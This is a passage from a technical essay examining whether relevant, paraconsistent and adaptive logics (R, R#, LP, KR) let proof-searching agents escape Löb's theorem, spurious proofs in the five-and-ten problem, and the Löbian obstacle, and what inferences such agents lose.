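Defenders of relevant arithmetic have said that it escapes Gödel's second theorem, a close relative of Löb's, which is another reason to think it might escape these theorems. Weber reviews Meyer's claim to have "repealed" Gödel's theorem in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*. Meyer had shown by elementary means that R# does not prove every sentence, using arithmetic modulo 2 as a model. Meyer and Mortensen observe in *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics* that this result escapes "incautious formulations" of Gödel's theorem.

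Calling a theory consistent can mean that it never proves a contradiction or that it leaves some sentence unproved. Explosion makes these equivalent, but without it a theory can prove a contradiction and still leave some sentence unproved. Meyer's elementary argument establishes only that R# leaves some sentence unproved, and he granted that showing it never proves both A and ¬A was still much harder.

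Löb's theorem also has different consequences for the two kinds of consistency. A classical theory that proves ¬□(0 = 1) also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 and so, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1. R doesn't allow the step from ¬□(0 = 1) to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. So even if Löb's theorem holds for R#, it doesn't by itself prevent R# from proving that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

A relevant theory to which Löb's theorem applies cannot prove that it is free of contradictions unless it contains one. Relevant logicians often add a constant f to R such that ¬A is equivalent to A → f. A theory proves f exactly when it proves some sentence and its negation. If it proves ¬□f, it also proves the equivalent sentence □f → f, and therefore proves f by Löb's theorem.

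### How much contraction Gödel's theorem needs

If rejecting explosion is not enough, the obvious candidate is contraction. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, examine which rules Gödel's argument needs. They assume very little: a set of sentences, a relation of one sentence following from another, and operators for "is provable" and "is refutable". Their argument uses a sentence p that is equivalent to "p is refutable", an idea they take from the logician Robert Jeroslow:

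1. Suppose p is refutable. The theory can check a refutation, so it proves that p is refutable. But this is equivalent to p, so p is provable.
2. By the same supposition, p is refutable. Being both provable and refutable, p makes the theory inconsistent.
3. So p implies that the theory is inconsistent.
4. If the theory refutes its own inconsistency, it therefore refutes p. It can check this refutation too, so it proves that p is refutable, and hence proves p. The theory is then inconsistent.

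Steps 1 and 2 of the argument both use the supposition that p is refutable, and using it twice requires contraction. Because this supposition is about what the theory can prove, Beklemishev and Shamkanov need only *□-contraction*, which is contraction restricted to statements of the form □A. The proof of Löb's theorem above also contracts only a formula of this form, □ψ at line 9. A logic that forbids reusing ordinary premises can therefore still have Löb's theorem if it allows reusing provability statements.

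The other rule they consider is *weakening*, which lets a proof contain premises it never uses. Gödel's theorem does not require weakening, which matters only for showing that all sentences equivalent to their own refutability are equivalent to each other. R has contraction but not weakening, so Gödel's theorem applies to any theory based on R that satisfies D1 to D3 and has the sentence p.

They also construct a system, S, where Löb's theorem does fail. S has many fixed points and an operator □ that obeys D1 to D3, but it lacks contraction. Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. In Peano arithmetic, Löb's theorem shows that it is. In S, any proof of such a sentence would have to contain a shorter proof of the same sentence, which would have to contain a still shorter one, and so on. No finite proof can do this, so the sentence is unprovable and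 the rule that infers A from □A → A fails.

Beklemishev and Shamkanov report that Löb's rule holds again in S*, a variant that allows infinite proofs, but that the formal version of Gödel's theorem, □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, still has no proof there (⊥ is a fixed contradiction). Classical provability logic usually has both the rule and the formula, but without contraction the rule can hold even when the formula has no proof.

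The paper calls S only a toy example. S contains no arithmetic. It also doesn't prove its own consistency, so it isn't a counterexample to the ordinary form of Gödel's theorem. Shamkanov considered a version of Peano arithmetic in *affine logic*, which has weakening but not contraction. □-contraction still holds in that version, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. The paper says there is still no convincing mathematical theory in a weak logic for which the theorem fails.

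Contraction can return in this way because a theory's axioms may imply it. In a case from set theory that Beklemishev and Shamkanov mention, Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction one can consistently assume that every property defines a set, which in classical logic leads to Russell's paradox. But adding the principle that sets with the same members are equal makes contraction provable. Equality can have a similar effect in arithmetic. Let A ⊗ B be a conjunction that consumes one use of A and one of B, and suppose that x = y allows y to replace x in any formula. Since x = x is a theorem, so is (x = x) ⊗ (x = x). Using x = y once to replace the second x in each equation gives (x = y) ⊗ (x = y), which provides two uses of x = y.

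The version of R# without contraction has only the weaker axiom N4 for equality, and contraction fails in it even for some equations, as in the step from 0 = 5 to 0 = 10. This makes it a better candidate than affine arithmetic for avoiding Löb's theorem, though contraction might still hold for provability statements. An agent using this logic could still derive the $0 estimate if it learned its action in some other way.

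Another disadvantage of affine logic for an agent is that, in its usual form, it has the vacuous conditional, since a contradiction implies everything and premises may go unused. An arithmetic with □-contraction in this logic would keep both principles that Slepnev's argument depends on.

### Using LP to trust a successor

The most direct attempt to give an agent a logic without Löb's theorem addressed an agent's trust in its successors rather than spurious proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. A parent should build a successor only if it can trust the successor's reasoning. If the successor acts on proofs, the parent needs to show that whatever the successor proves is true, that is, □φ → φ for every relevant φ. But if parent and successor use the same theory, then by Löb's theorem the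 parent can prove this only for the φ it can already prove. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

In 2015, a forum user listed as IAFF User 4 posted *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft*, which proposed a theory called PA⋆. PA⋆ is based on LP and includes a truth schema, so the parent agent can prove □φ → φ for every φ. If Löb's theorem held in PA⋆, the theory would prove every sentence. The user argued that PA⋆ does not prove every sentence, and that Löb's theorem must therefore fail in it.

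One commenter pointed out that the parent has to prove that for every number n, if φ(n) is provable then φ(n) is true, with the numeral for n inserted in the provability statement. A single conditional about a formula with a free variable would not justify trusting a successor that may face infinitely many cases.

Another commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails. The author admitted that the argument from the truth schema was an unsatisfactory answer and offered two guesses. The one the author thought more likely was that the required fixed points might not exist when □ is added to LP. But the author's discussion of Curry's paradox relies on such a fixed point, and arithmetic normally provides them through coding.

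For LP's own conditional, the formula (A ∧ (A → B)) → B is a tautology, contrary to the other guess, and only the *rule* of modus ponens fails. The proof of Löb's theorem therefore breaks at line 3, but the agent loses both the theorem and its ability to work out what a program does.

An agent designer would naturally want to replace LP's conditional with one that has modus ponens. The author warned that any conditional satisfying contraction would be vulnerable to Curry's paradox, but thought that the conditional of RM3, another three-valued logic, would be safe. It isn't safe if the Curry sentence can contain it. In RM3, A → B is false when A is t or b and B is f, and true when A is f. If B is false, a sentence C equivalent to "if C is true, then B" can't have any of the three values, because the conditional is false when C is t or b and true when C is f. RM3's conditional also satisfies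 contraction, so the author's warning applies to it.

The commenter also asked whether an agent that proves "this action achieves G" actually achieves G, and noted that the *procrastination paradox* shows it does not always. In this paradox, each agent in an endless sequence leaves a task to the next, trusting that the next will see it done, so nobody ever does it. The commenter asked whether proof in PA⋆ guarantees truth for some class of sentences, and whether the agent does any better than one using Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that the whole system, including that axiom, is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system is inconsistent and proves everything. Nobody in the discussion answered. This matters more for an agent than whether Löb's theorem survives, because trusting a successor is useless if the successor's proofs are unreliable.

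The draft also has to deal with contradictory results. In a paraconsistent theory, an agent might prove both a → G and a → ¬G, where a says that it takes the action. The draft suggested that the agent could respond when it noticed the contradiction. A commenter objected that the agent has no way to notice anything, because it simply acts once it proves a → G. The commenter then proposed a stricter condition for acting:

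(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G)

The commenter expected this condition to bring back many of the old difficulties, because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The author replied that the condition might work, since it only requires a to imply that G has the value t, "true only". The author added that paraconsistent agents should have to meet it, because otherwise they would take actions they could prove would fail. The author also said that nearly everything of interest in PA⋆ was consistent anyway.

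The commenter's suspicion was justified, because with LP's conditional the stricter condition still allows the bad case, in which G is both achieved and not achieved. If a is t and G is b, then a ⊃ G, a ⊃ ¬G and ¬(a ⊃ ¬G) are all b, so the whole condition has a designated value. In LP, ¬(a ⊃ ¬G) is also equivalent to a ∧ G, so the agent would have to prove that it will take the action before it could take it.

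### Weaker axioms for knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) keeps classical logic and changes what the agent can conclude about its own knowledge and beliefs. Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Logicians often use the system S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Both satisfy D1 to D3 with K or B in place of □, so both lead to Löb's theorem if the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences.

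Löb's theorem makes an agent that reasons in S5 or KD45 inconsistent. S5 has the axiom Kφ → φ, since knowledge must be true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every φ. KD45 requires consistent beliefs, which gives ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ), so the conditional B(φ ∧ ¬φ) → (φ ∧ ¬φ) holds vacuously. The agent believes this conditional because it believes whatever the logic proves, and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction φ ∧ ¬φ.

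Ahrenbach avoids both results by dropping *positive introspection*, the counterpart of D3. The two new logics also drop negative introspection, which would bring positive introspection back:

| Principle | S5 and KD45 | LSED^R | LSED^S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: Kφ → φ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ and Bφ → BBφ | Yes | No | No |
| Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ and ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Yes | No | No |
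| Consistent belief: Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge entails belief: Kφ → Bφ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | No | Yes | No |
| Supported belief: Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | No | Yes | Yes |

Under reasonable belief, an agent who believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. Supported belief, which follows from reasonable belief in LSED^R, requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ, which would make the agent believe that all its beliefs were knowledge. This stronger axiom would also restore positive introspection when combined with the axiom that knowledge entails belief.

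To show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, Ahrenbach gives a model with two worlds, w and v. At both worlds, the agent considers only v possible, where p is false. The agent doesn't believe p at v, so Bp → p is true there. At w, the agent therefore believes Bp → p but doesn't believe p.

This model contains no self-referential sentences, even though they were the reason for changing the axioms. At v, the agent believes a sentence exactly when that sentence is true, because v is the only world the agent considers possible there. A sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence" would therefore have to be true at v exactly when it was false. The model shows that the axioms alone don't imply Löb's theorem, but not whether the theorem follows once the agent can form the sentences Ahrenbach wants it to reason about.

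For knowledge, adding them is fatal. Let φ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Kφ, "the agent does not know this sentence":

1. Kφ → φ. (Truth.)
2. Kφ → ¬Kφ. (From 1 and the meaning of φ.)
3. ¬Kφ. (From 2.)
4. φ. (From 3 and the meaning of φ.)
5. Kφ. (From 4, because the agent knows every theorem.)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the derivation never uses introspection. Ahrenbach mentions that the truth axiom seems to cause inconsistency when the agent can reflect on its knowledge in this way. But both new logics keep the axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so this simpler paradox still arises in them even though they avoid Löb's theorem.

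Dropping the counterpart of D3 may not block Löb's theorem, even without the truth axiom. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) cites a result by Franco Montagna about formulas that, like □, apply to coded sentences. Löb's theorem can be proved for such a formula without D3 if the formula satisfies D1 and the theory proves both a general form of D2, covering all sentences at once, and that the formula holds of all logical axioms.

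There is also a limit to how much changing these axioms could help with spurious proofs. A designer can choose what an agent believes about its own beliefs, but the □ in Slepnev's argument means that a program will find a certain list of formulas. Peano arithmetic proves D3 for that meaning of □ whichever axioms the designer chooses for belief.

### Premises that can be used only once

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced, treats premises as resources. It has neither contraction nor weakening for ordinary premises, so a proof must use each of them exactly once. If a vending machine turns a dollar into a candy bar, the dollar is gone afterwards. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* discusses a proposal to describe an agent's choices in this way. For the five-and-ten problem, the proposal starts with two implications:

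- Start → End ⊗ $5
- Start → End ⊗ $10

The agent looks for a proof of Start → End ⊗ $X with X as large as possible. Either action uses up Start, so the agent can't take both bills. Each action also produces a token, "I took five" or "I took ten", which implies that the agent's program M returns the corresponding answer. The agent obtains a token only by acting, so it cannot use its source code to work out its action in advance.

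If the agent learned beforehand that M returns "five", it could still prove absurd claims about taking the $10. Taking the $10 would yield the opposite answer and so a contradiction, and in linear logic anything follows from the constant 0, including that the agent gets a million dollars. An agent that seeks the largest provable amount would then take the $10, so it could not have correctly learned that M returns "five". Slepnev gave this defence of his agent in 2010, and it depends on how the agent searches, not on the ban on reusing premises.

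In the discussion, the proposal's author says that it was meant to provide a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that they match the output of a particular program, rather than to solve the problem of spurious proofs. The framework has no provability statement, so it cannot show whether Löb's theorem would fail in it. It also exempts the tokens from the ban on copying.

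A commenter explained why an agent might need that exemption. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to use the fact that its program takes one box both in working out what the predictor did and in making its own choice. If it could use the fact only once, it could no longer connect its choice to the prediction.

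## What the agent can no longer infer

Armstrong conceded that an AI using a paraconsistent logic could solve fewer problems. Much of the loss comes from giving up disjunctive syllogism, which an agent needs whenever it works something out by elimination.

### Ruling out a fault

Suppose a lamp doesn't light, and a repair agent knows that either the bulb or the fuse has blown. It tests the bulb and finds that it works. The rest should be easy:

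1. bulb ∨ fuse. (One of the two has blown.)
2. ¬bulb. (The test.)
3. (bulb ∧ ¬bulb) ∨ (fuse ∧ ¬bulb). (From 1 and 2, by adjunction and distribution.)
4. fuse. (From 3, because the first alternative is impossible.)

LP and R both allow line 3, but neither allows line 4. The agent can conclude only that the fuse has blown or that the bulb both has and hasn't blown, so it can't determine what to replace. Adaptive logics start from conclusions like this and discard the contradictory alternative by default.

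One reason to refuse line 4 is that, as Jay Garfield pointed out, someone who wrongly believes A may infer "A or B", later discover that A is false, and then infer B without ever having evidence for it. If the agent accepted line 1 only because of a mistaken report that the bulb had blown, it would now replace a working fuse. Edwin Mares replied that false beliefs can lead a reasoner astray through any rule, so the example gives no special reason to reject this one.

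Plumwood, in *Some False Laws of Logic*, objects to the rule itself, arguing that its premises are not sufficient for its conclusion because it leaves out an assumption the reasoner has no right to omit. In the lamp example, this would be that the bulb has not both blown and not blown. Plumwood's list of false laws also includes commutation, which swaps the antecedents of a nested conditional. R accepts commutation, so if Plumwood is right, R is still too strong.

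Routley (1984) defines relevantism as the view that classical logic is incorrect because disjunctive syllogism sometimes leads from truth to falsity, and notes that other relevant logicians, including Belnap, Dunn and Meyer, had heavily criticised this view. A designer can therefore use R without believing that disjunctive syllogism is a fallacy.

In R, a programmer can also make elimination possible by choosing the right conditional. Suppose the agent knows that the lamp is unlit and has this rule:

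(¬bulb ∧ ¬fuse) → lit

From this it can derive "bulb ∨ fuse", but the test of the bulb takes it no further. (In the six-value table, let "bulb" and "lit" be 2 and "fuse" be 0.) Now suppose the programmer writes the rule as a nested conditional:

¬bulb → (¬fuse → lit)

The test gives ¬fuse → lit by modus ponens. Contraposition turns this into ¬lit → fuse, and since the lamp is unlit, the fuse has blown. The two rules are equivalent in classical logic, but the second does not follow from the first in R.

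Stephen Read suggested that everyday "or" often has this stronger meaning, so that "A or B" means ¬A → B. Critics reply that there is no evidence that speakers distinguish two kinds of "or". A programmer can ignore this dispute, but has to foresee which eliminations the agent will need. Rewriting the rule as a conditional doesn't help in LP, because LP's conditional lacks modus ponens.

### Elimination among theorems

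The repair agent reasons from observations, whereas a proof-searching agent mostly combines theorems. For theorems there is a more limited rule, which logicians call γ:

If A and ¬A ∨ B are both theorems, then B is a theorem.

Disjunctive syllogism applies to any premises, including contradictory assumptions, whereas the rule γ applies only to what a system proves without assumptions. *γ-admissibility in first order relevant logics* explains that relevant logicians can accept γ for the theorems of a logic but not for theories in general, because an inconsistent theory closed under γ would contain every statement.

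Ackermann included γ in his system of 1956, and Anderson and Belnap obtained their logic E by removing it. Anderson then asked whether E might still satisfy γ. He expected that he or Belnap could usually find a proof of B when given the two premises, but Belnap had suggested no specific method for finding one. Meyer and Dunn (1969) showed in *E, R and γ* that γ holds for both E and R.

*Failures of γ* (Øgaard and Standefer, 2025) shows that the proof is very short for some logics. A logic is *prime* if it proves A ∨ B only when it proves A or proves B. Suppose a consistent prime logic proves A and ¬A ∨ B. Since it is prime, it proves ¬A or proves B. It can't prove ¬A, because it proves A and is consistent, so it proves B. R is not prime, since it proves p ∨ ¬p but neither p nor ¬p, so Meyer and Dunn needed a much longer proof.

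Their result lets an agent that searches for theorems of R use γ as a shortcut without proving anything that isn't a theorem of R. If the agent needs a proof in R itself, though, it may have to start again. Anderson and Belnap complained that the result guarantees a proof of B but doesn't connect that proof in any natural way with the proofs of A and ¬A ∨ B. Øgaard and Standefer know of only one positive answer to this complaint, which applies to systems that test a formula by trying to construct a counterexample to it.

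A designer can also lose γ by making the logic stronger. Suppose we add the axiom A ∨ (A → B) to R. One instance of it is

¬(p → p) ∨ (¬(p → p) → q)

Since p → p is also a theorem, γ would give ¬(p → p) → q, whose two sides share no variable. Øgaard and Standefer conclude that no relevant logic can have both this axiom and γ.

None of this helps the repair agent, because "the bulb works" is not a theorem of logic. An agent that reasons about programs needs γ to hold for arithmetic, and γ can hold for a logic without holding for every theory built on it.

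### A theorem that relevant arithmetic cannot prove

Meyer hoped that γ would hold for R#, his relevant version of Peano arithmetic. R# proves all the axioms of Peano arithmetic and of classical logic when they are written with "and", "or" and "not". If γ held, R# would therefore prove every theorem of classical Peano arithmetic written this way.

Meyer also saw that no elementary proof of γ could exist. An elementary argument using finite models shows that R# does not prove 0 = 1. If γ held, R# would contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic couldn't prove 0 = 1 either. An elementary proof of γ would therefore yield an elementary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

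γ fails for R#. Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, found a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which they call QRF, that R# cannot prove. QRF is *strictly positive*, meaning it contains no negation.

The argument uses the complex numbers, which satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic except the one saying that 0 is not a successor, since 0 is the successor of −1. Even induction holds, because any property expressible with addition, multiplication and equality is true of only finitely many complex numbers or of all but finitely many. Suppose such a property is true of 0, and is true of x + 1 whenever it is true of x. Then it is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it were false of some number c, it would also be false of c − 1, c − 2 and so on. It would then be true of infinitely many numbers and false of infinitely many, which is impossible.

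So a sentence that is false of the complex numbers can't be proved from these remaining axioms. Friedman and Meyer show that every strictly positive sentence provable in R# is also provable from these axioms. R# therefore can't prove any strictly positive theorem of Peano arithmetic that is false of the complex numbers.

The following sentence, which we can call Q, meets this description. For every odd number n from 3 upwards, there is a number x that differs from every square by an amount with no factor in common with n. If n is 3, for example, x can be 2. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so the difference between 2 and a square is never a multiple of 3. Writing n as 2k + 3, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "for some", we can state Q without negation:

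∀k ∃x ∀y ∃u ∃v ∃w: ux + w(2k + 3) = uy² + v(2k + 3) + 1

The equation requires some multiple of x − y² to be one more than a multiple of n, which is possible exactly when x − y² and n have no common factor. In the complex numbers, k can be −3/2. Then 2k + 3 is 0, and the equation becomes ux = uy² + 1. Every complex number x has a square root, and when y is that root, the equation becomes ux = ux + 1, which is impossible, so Q is false in the complex numbers.

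Slaney describes a translation that shows how γ fails. If A contains no arrow, Peano arithmetic proves A exactly when R# proves "A, or 0 ≠ 0". So R# proves both 0 = 0 and "Q, or 0 ≠ 0", but it doesn't prove Q, because it can't use 0 = 0 to rule out 0 ≠ 0.

R# still proves every correct sum and product. It also proves every true statement that some equation has a solution, because it can check the numbers that solve it. One can write "this program halts and returns 5" as such a statement, so an agent using R# can confirm the result of any finished run. But R# can't prove some general laws, such as Q, which an agent might use to predict what a program will do without running it.

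The agent could also search for theorems of the form "A, or 0 ≠ 0" and treat each as a proof of A. But this would bring back all of classical arithmetic for statements without arrows, including every vacuous material conditional, which the agent would still have to ignore when comparing actions.

### Restoring the missing theorems

One extension of R#, called R##, adds the *ω-rule*, which lets us infer that A holds of all numbers from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every number. R## satisfies γ and so has all the classical theorems. But a proof that uses the ω-rule has infinitely many premises, so no program can write it out or check it line by line. Slaney calls the rule "unusable in general", and a proof-searching agent couldn't use it. Adding the rule also wouldn't remove the spurious conditional from the five-and-ten problem, because every proof in R# is also a proof in R##.

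Friedman and Meyer asked whether there is a system between R# and R## that a computer could axiomatise and that satisfies γ in a natural way. Slaney's arithmetic R♮ comes close. It adds one axiom to R#:

0 = x′ → 0 = 1

The original reason for this axiom was a problem with fractions. Since 4/6 = 2/3, the equation 4/6 = 1 should imply 2/3 = 1. Under the usual rule that a/b = c/d is equivalent to ad = bc, this means that 4 = 6 should imply 2 = 3. R# does not prove that implication, because 6 − 4 = 2 does not divide 3 − 2 = 1. Any extension of R# to fractions that keeps this rule and ordinary reasoning about equality therefore adds new theorems about whole numbers. This would matter to an agent that multiplies utilities by probabilities.

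R♮ removes the difficulty. Slaney shows that it satisfies γ for formulas without arrows, which is enough to recover every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Whether it satisfies γ for all formulas is still open. However, R♮ does not lie between R# and R##, because R## keeps the finite models that the new axiom rules out.

The new axiom makes things worse for the agent that takes the $5. In R#, the agent could not prove that the $10 bill yields 7. In R♮, 0 = 5 implies 0 = 1 and therefore every equation, so the agent can prove any utility for the $10 bill, as in classical logic.

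### How hard it is to search for proofs

In classical propositional logic, a program can decide whether a formula is a theorem by checking its truth table. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that propositional R is undecidable, which means no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem of R. Katalin Bimbó lists E and a related system, T, as undecidable too.

The formulas need only a few variables. The 1984 proof was meant to cover formulas with five, and *Four Variables Suffice* (Urquhart, 2007) reduces the number to four. But Slaney showed that formulas built only from the constants t and f express exactly 3,088 different propositions in R, so a program can decide them.

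Searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic is already an undecidable problem, but R makes the purely logical steps much harder. A designer also can't set a search limit that is sure to be long enough, because R is undecidable. If a program could calculate, from a formula's length, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide R by checking every proof up to that bound.

Some fragments of R are decidable. Saul Kripke found a method for formulas that contain only the arrow, and Belnap and others extended his approach. But *The complexity of decision procedures in relevance logic II* proves that the fragment with both the arrow and "and" has no *primitive recursive* decision procedure. A primitive recursive procedure fixes the number of times each loop will repeat before the loop starts. Its running time can be as large as 2^n, 2^(2^n), or a tower of n such powers, but none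 of these is enough in the worst case.

Typical cases can be much easier. *A Mechanized Decision Procedure for Non-Classical Logics* describes a program, KRIPKE, whose proof searches usually took only a few seconds of processor time. Dropping the distribution axiom makes R decidable, but γ then fails, as Øgaard and Standefer report.

### Four-valued databases and beliefs

Computer scientists have made more practical use of a simpler relative of R whose formulas contain no arrows. Belnap proposed it in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources. Each basic statement has one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told that it is true, false, both or neither. One statement implies another if the second is at least true whenever the first is. This relation is called *first-degree entailment*. When A and B contain no arrows, A → B is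 a theorem of R exactly when A implies B in this sense.

Hector Levesque used a similar idea in the 1980s to separate what an agent explicitly believes from everything that follows classically from those beliefs. Checking explicit belief can be fast when the database is a list of clauses, each of which joins basic statements or their negations with "or". A query clause follows if it contains all the parts of some stored clause, so a program can compare the query with each stored clause instead of trying every combination of truth values. However, putting statements into this form can make them much longer.

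The repair agent's database has two clauses, "bulb or fuse" and "not bulb". The query "bulb or fuse or switch" succeeds because it contains the first clause. The query "fuse" fails because it contains neither clause. Deriving "fuse" by elimination would require combining the two clauses, and the method never combines clauses, which is part of why it is fast.

This logic would not protect an agent from spurious proofs either. Suppose the database contains "A() ≠ 10" and the query is "A() ≠ 10, or U() = 0". The query succeeds because it contains the stored clause, and it is the material form of the spurious conditional "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". To avoid this, the designer needs an arrow that is not defined in terms of "not" and "or". BN4, a four-valued logic with such an arrow, is among the logics for which Øgaard and Standefer prove that γ fails.

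More recent work keeps classical logic for the world and uses relevant logic only for beliefs. Vigiani, in *Reasoning with Relevant Epistemic Logics*, starts from the problem of *logical omniscience*, which is that an agent in standard logics of belief believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. Vigiani wants agents whose beliefs are closed under some simple inferences, but no more than a real reasoner could manage. The world contains no contradictions, but an agent may receive contradictory reports from equally reliable sources, and it should not then believe everything.

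Vigiani does this with modal operators that mark where the weaker logic applies. A designer could similarly use classical logic to reason about a proof-searching agent while the agent itself used a relevant logic. That would make the agent easier to analyse, but the agent would still have only the weaker logic for predicting the results of its actions.

### Cooperation that depends on Löb's theorem

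Giving up contraction as well, in the hope of blocking Löb's theorem, would have a different drawback, because FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, relies on that theorem.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first":

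1. □A → B, and □B → A. (From the code of the two programs.)
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). (From 1.)
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). (From 3 and 2, by chaining.)
5. A ∧ B. (From 4, by Löb's theorem.)

Lines 1 to 4 can still be derived in a logic without contraction, but line 4 establishes only that the programs cooperate if there is a proof that they do. Without Löb's theorem, nothing guarantees that such a proof exists, and a FairBot defects if it finds none. Two FairBots could therefore defect against each other.

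Beklemishev and Shamkanov's logic S shows how FairBot could defect against itself. When FairBot plays against itself, it cooperates exactly when the theory proves that it cooperates, so the statement that it cooperates is equivalent to its own provability. In S, statements of this kind have no proof. S contains no arithmetic, so it can't describe FairBot, but a stronger theory that also left such statements unproved would make FairBot defect.

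Two programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem if each checks that the other's code is identical to its own. The paper calls such a program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with an opponent that defects, but it defects against any program with different code, even one that implements the same rule. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that search for proofs in a theory incompatible with its own.

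A more selective program, PrudentBot, also uses Löb's theorem. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and a stronger theory proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but, unlike FairBot, defects against a program that always cooperates.

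The proof for FairBot contains no vacuous conditional, because both programs do cooperate, as proved. So a designer who wants to block spurious proofs without losing this kind of cooperation has a reason to replace the conditional but keep contraction. R does this, although provability in R# has not yet been shown to satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem.

### KR: disjunctive syllogism without the vacuous conditional

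A little-known logic called KR goes further towards classical logic. It adds explosion to R as an axiom:

(A ∧ ¬A) → B

Adding disjunctive syllogism in the form (¬A ∧ (A ∨ B)) → B would also give KR, so the repair agent can conclude that the fuse has blown. KR still lacks both the vacuous conditional ¬A → (A → B) and A → (B → A). It is no longer a relevant logic, because the two sides of the explosion axiom need not share a variable. The search for proofs also remains undecidable, because Urquhart's work on undecidability covers KR too.

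The philosophical case for KR draws on Gilbert Harman's distinction between implication, which relates statements, and inference, which changes what someone believes. A person who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs should give one of them up rather than infer an unrelated claim. But this is advice about changing beliefs, and it leaves open whether a contradiction implies every statement.

Greg Restall proposed a looser connection between the two. If an argument is valid, it is a mistake to accept its premises and reject its conclusion. Explosion passes this test because accepting a contradiction is always a mistake. The vacuous conditional fails it because someone who drove to work can accept that she did not take the train and reject "if I took the train, I arrived on the Moon" without making a mistake.

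The test alone can't settle the choice of logic, because some formulas that are equivalent in R get different results. A → (B → B) passes, since rejecting "if B then B" is always a mistake. Swapping the antecedents turns it into B → (A → B), which fails. A defender of KR can reply that passing the test is necessary for validity but not sufficient, and neither formula is a theorem of KR.

KR blocks the spurious conditional in the propositional five-and-ten problem. We can show this with two worlds. In the first, the normal world, the agent takes the $5 and gets 5. In the second, it takes the $10 and gets 10. A → B is true at the normal world exactly when B is true at every world where A is. All the premises from the earlier version are true at the normal world, including a₁₀ → u₁₀. But a₁₀ → u₀ is false there, because at the second world the agent takes the $10 and doesn't get 0.

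KR also blocks Armstrong's sentence L in arithmetic. The model again has two worlds. Correct equations are true only at the normal world, and incorrect equations are true at neither. At the second world every negated equation is true and no equation is, so A() ≠ 1 → U() = u is false at the normal world for every u. As in R#, this also rules out the conditional with the correct utility.

The five-and-ten problem in arithmetic is another matter. KR contains R, so the four-line proof that the $10 yields 0 still works. Explosion then adds every other number. Suppose again that the theory proves A() = 5:

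1. A() = 10 → 5 = 10. (N4, since A() = 5 is a theorem.)
2. 5 = 10 → 0 = 0. (Multiply both sides by 0.)
3. 0 = 0 → 5 ≠ 10. (In R#, 0 = 0 implies every theorem, as Slaney notes.)
4. 5 = 10 → (5 = 10 ∧ 5 ≠ 10). (From 2 and 3, since 5 = 10 also implies itself.)
5. (5 = 10 ∧ 5 ≠ 10) → U() = 7. (Explosion.)
6. A() = 10 → U() = 7. (From 1, 4 and 5, by chaining.)

Line 2 relies on the fact that multiplying by 0 always gives 0. Zero has caused problems in relevant arithmetic before. *Relevant Robinson's arithmetic* (1979) shows that a weaker theory of numbers collapses into classical arithmetic when it includes zero, but does not collapse in the same way when it starts from 1.

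The first four lines are already provable in R#, but they cause no further problems there because a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In KR a contradiction does imply everything, so any number could replace 7 in line 5. An agent that takes the $5 can therefore prove every possible utility for the $10 bill.

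## Adaptive logics: classical reasoning until a contradiction appears

The repair agent using R could not decide between a blown fuse and a contradiction about the bulb. Most people would dismiss the contradiction at once and reconsider it only if the reports about the bulb turned out to conflict. Adaptive logics turn this way of reasoning into a procedure.

The Belgian logician Diderik Batens developed the first adaptive logics for theories that scientists intended to be consistent but that turn out not to be. Batens explains in *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs* (2002) that scientists reason from such a theory, rather than simply discarding it, to find out where the contradictions are and what a replacement has to look like. For this they need a logic that blocks some uses of the classical rules where the theory contradicts itself and allows all of them everywhere else.

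An adaptive logic has three parts:

- A weak logic, called the *lower limit logic*. Conclusions drawn with it alone are permanent.
- A set of *abnormalities*, which are formulas that the reasoner assumes to be false until the premises show otherwise. They are usually contradictions of the form A ∧ ¬A.
- A *strategy*, which determines which lines of a proof to withdraw when an assumption fails.

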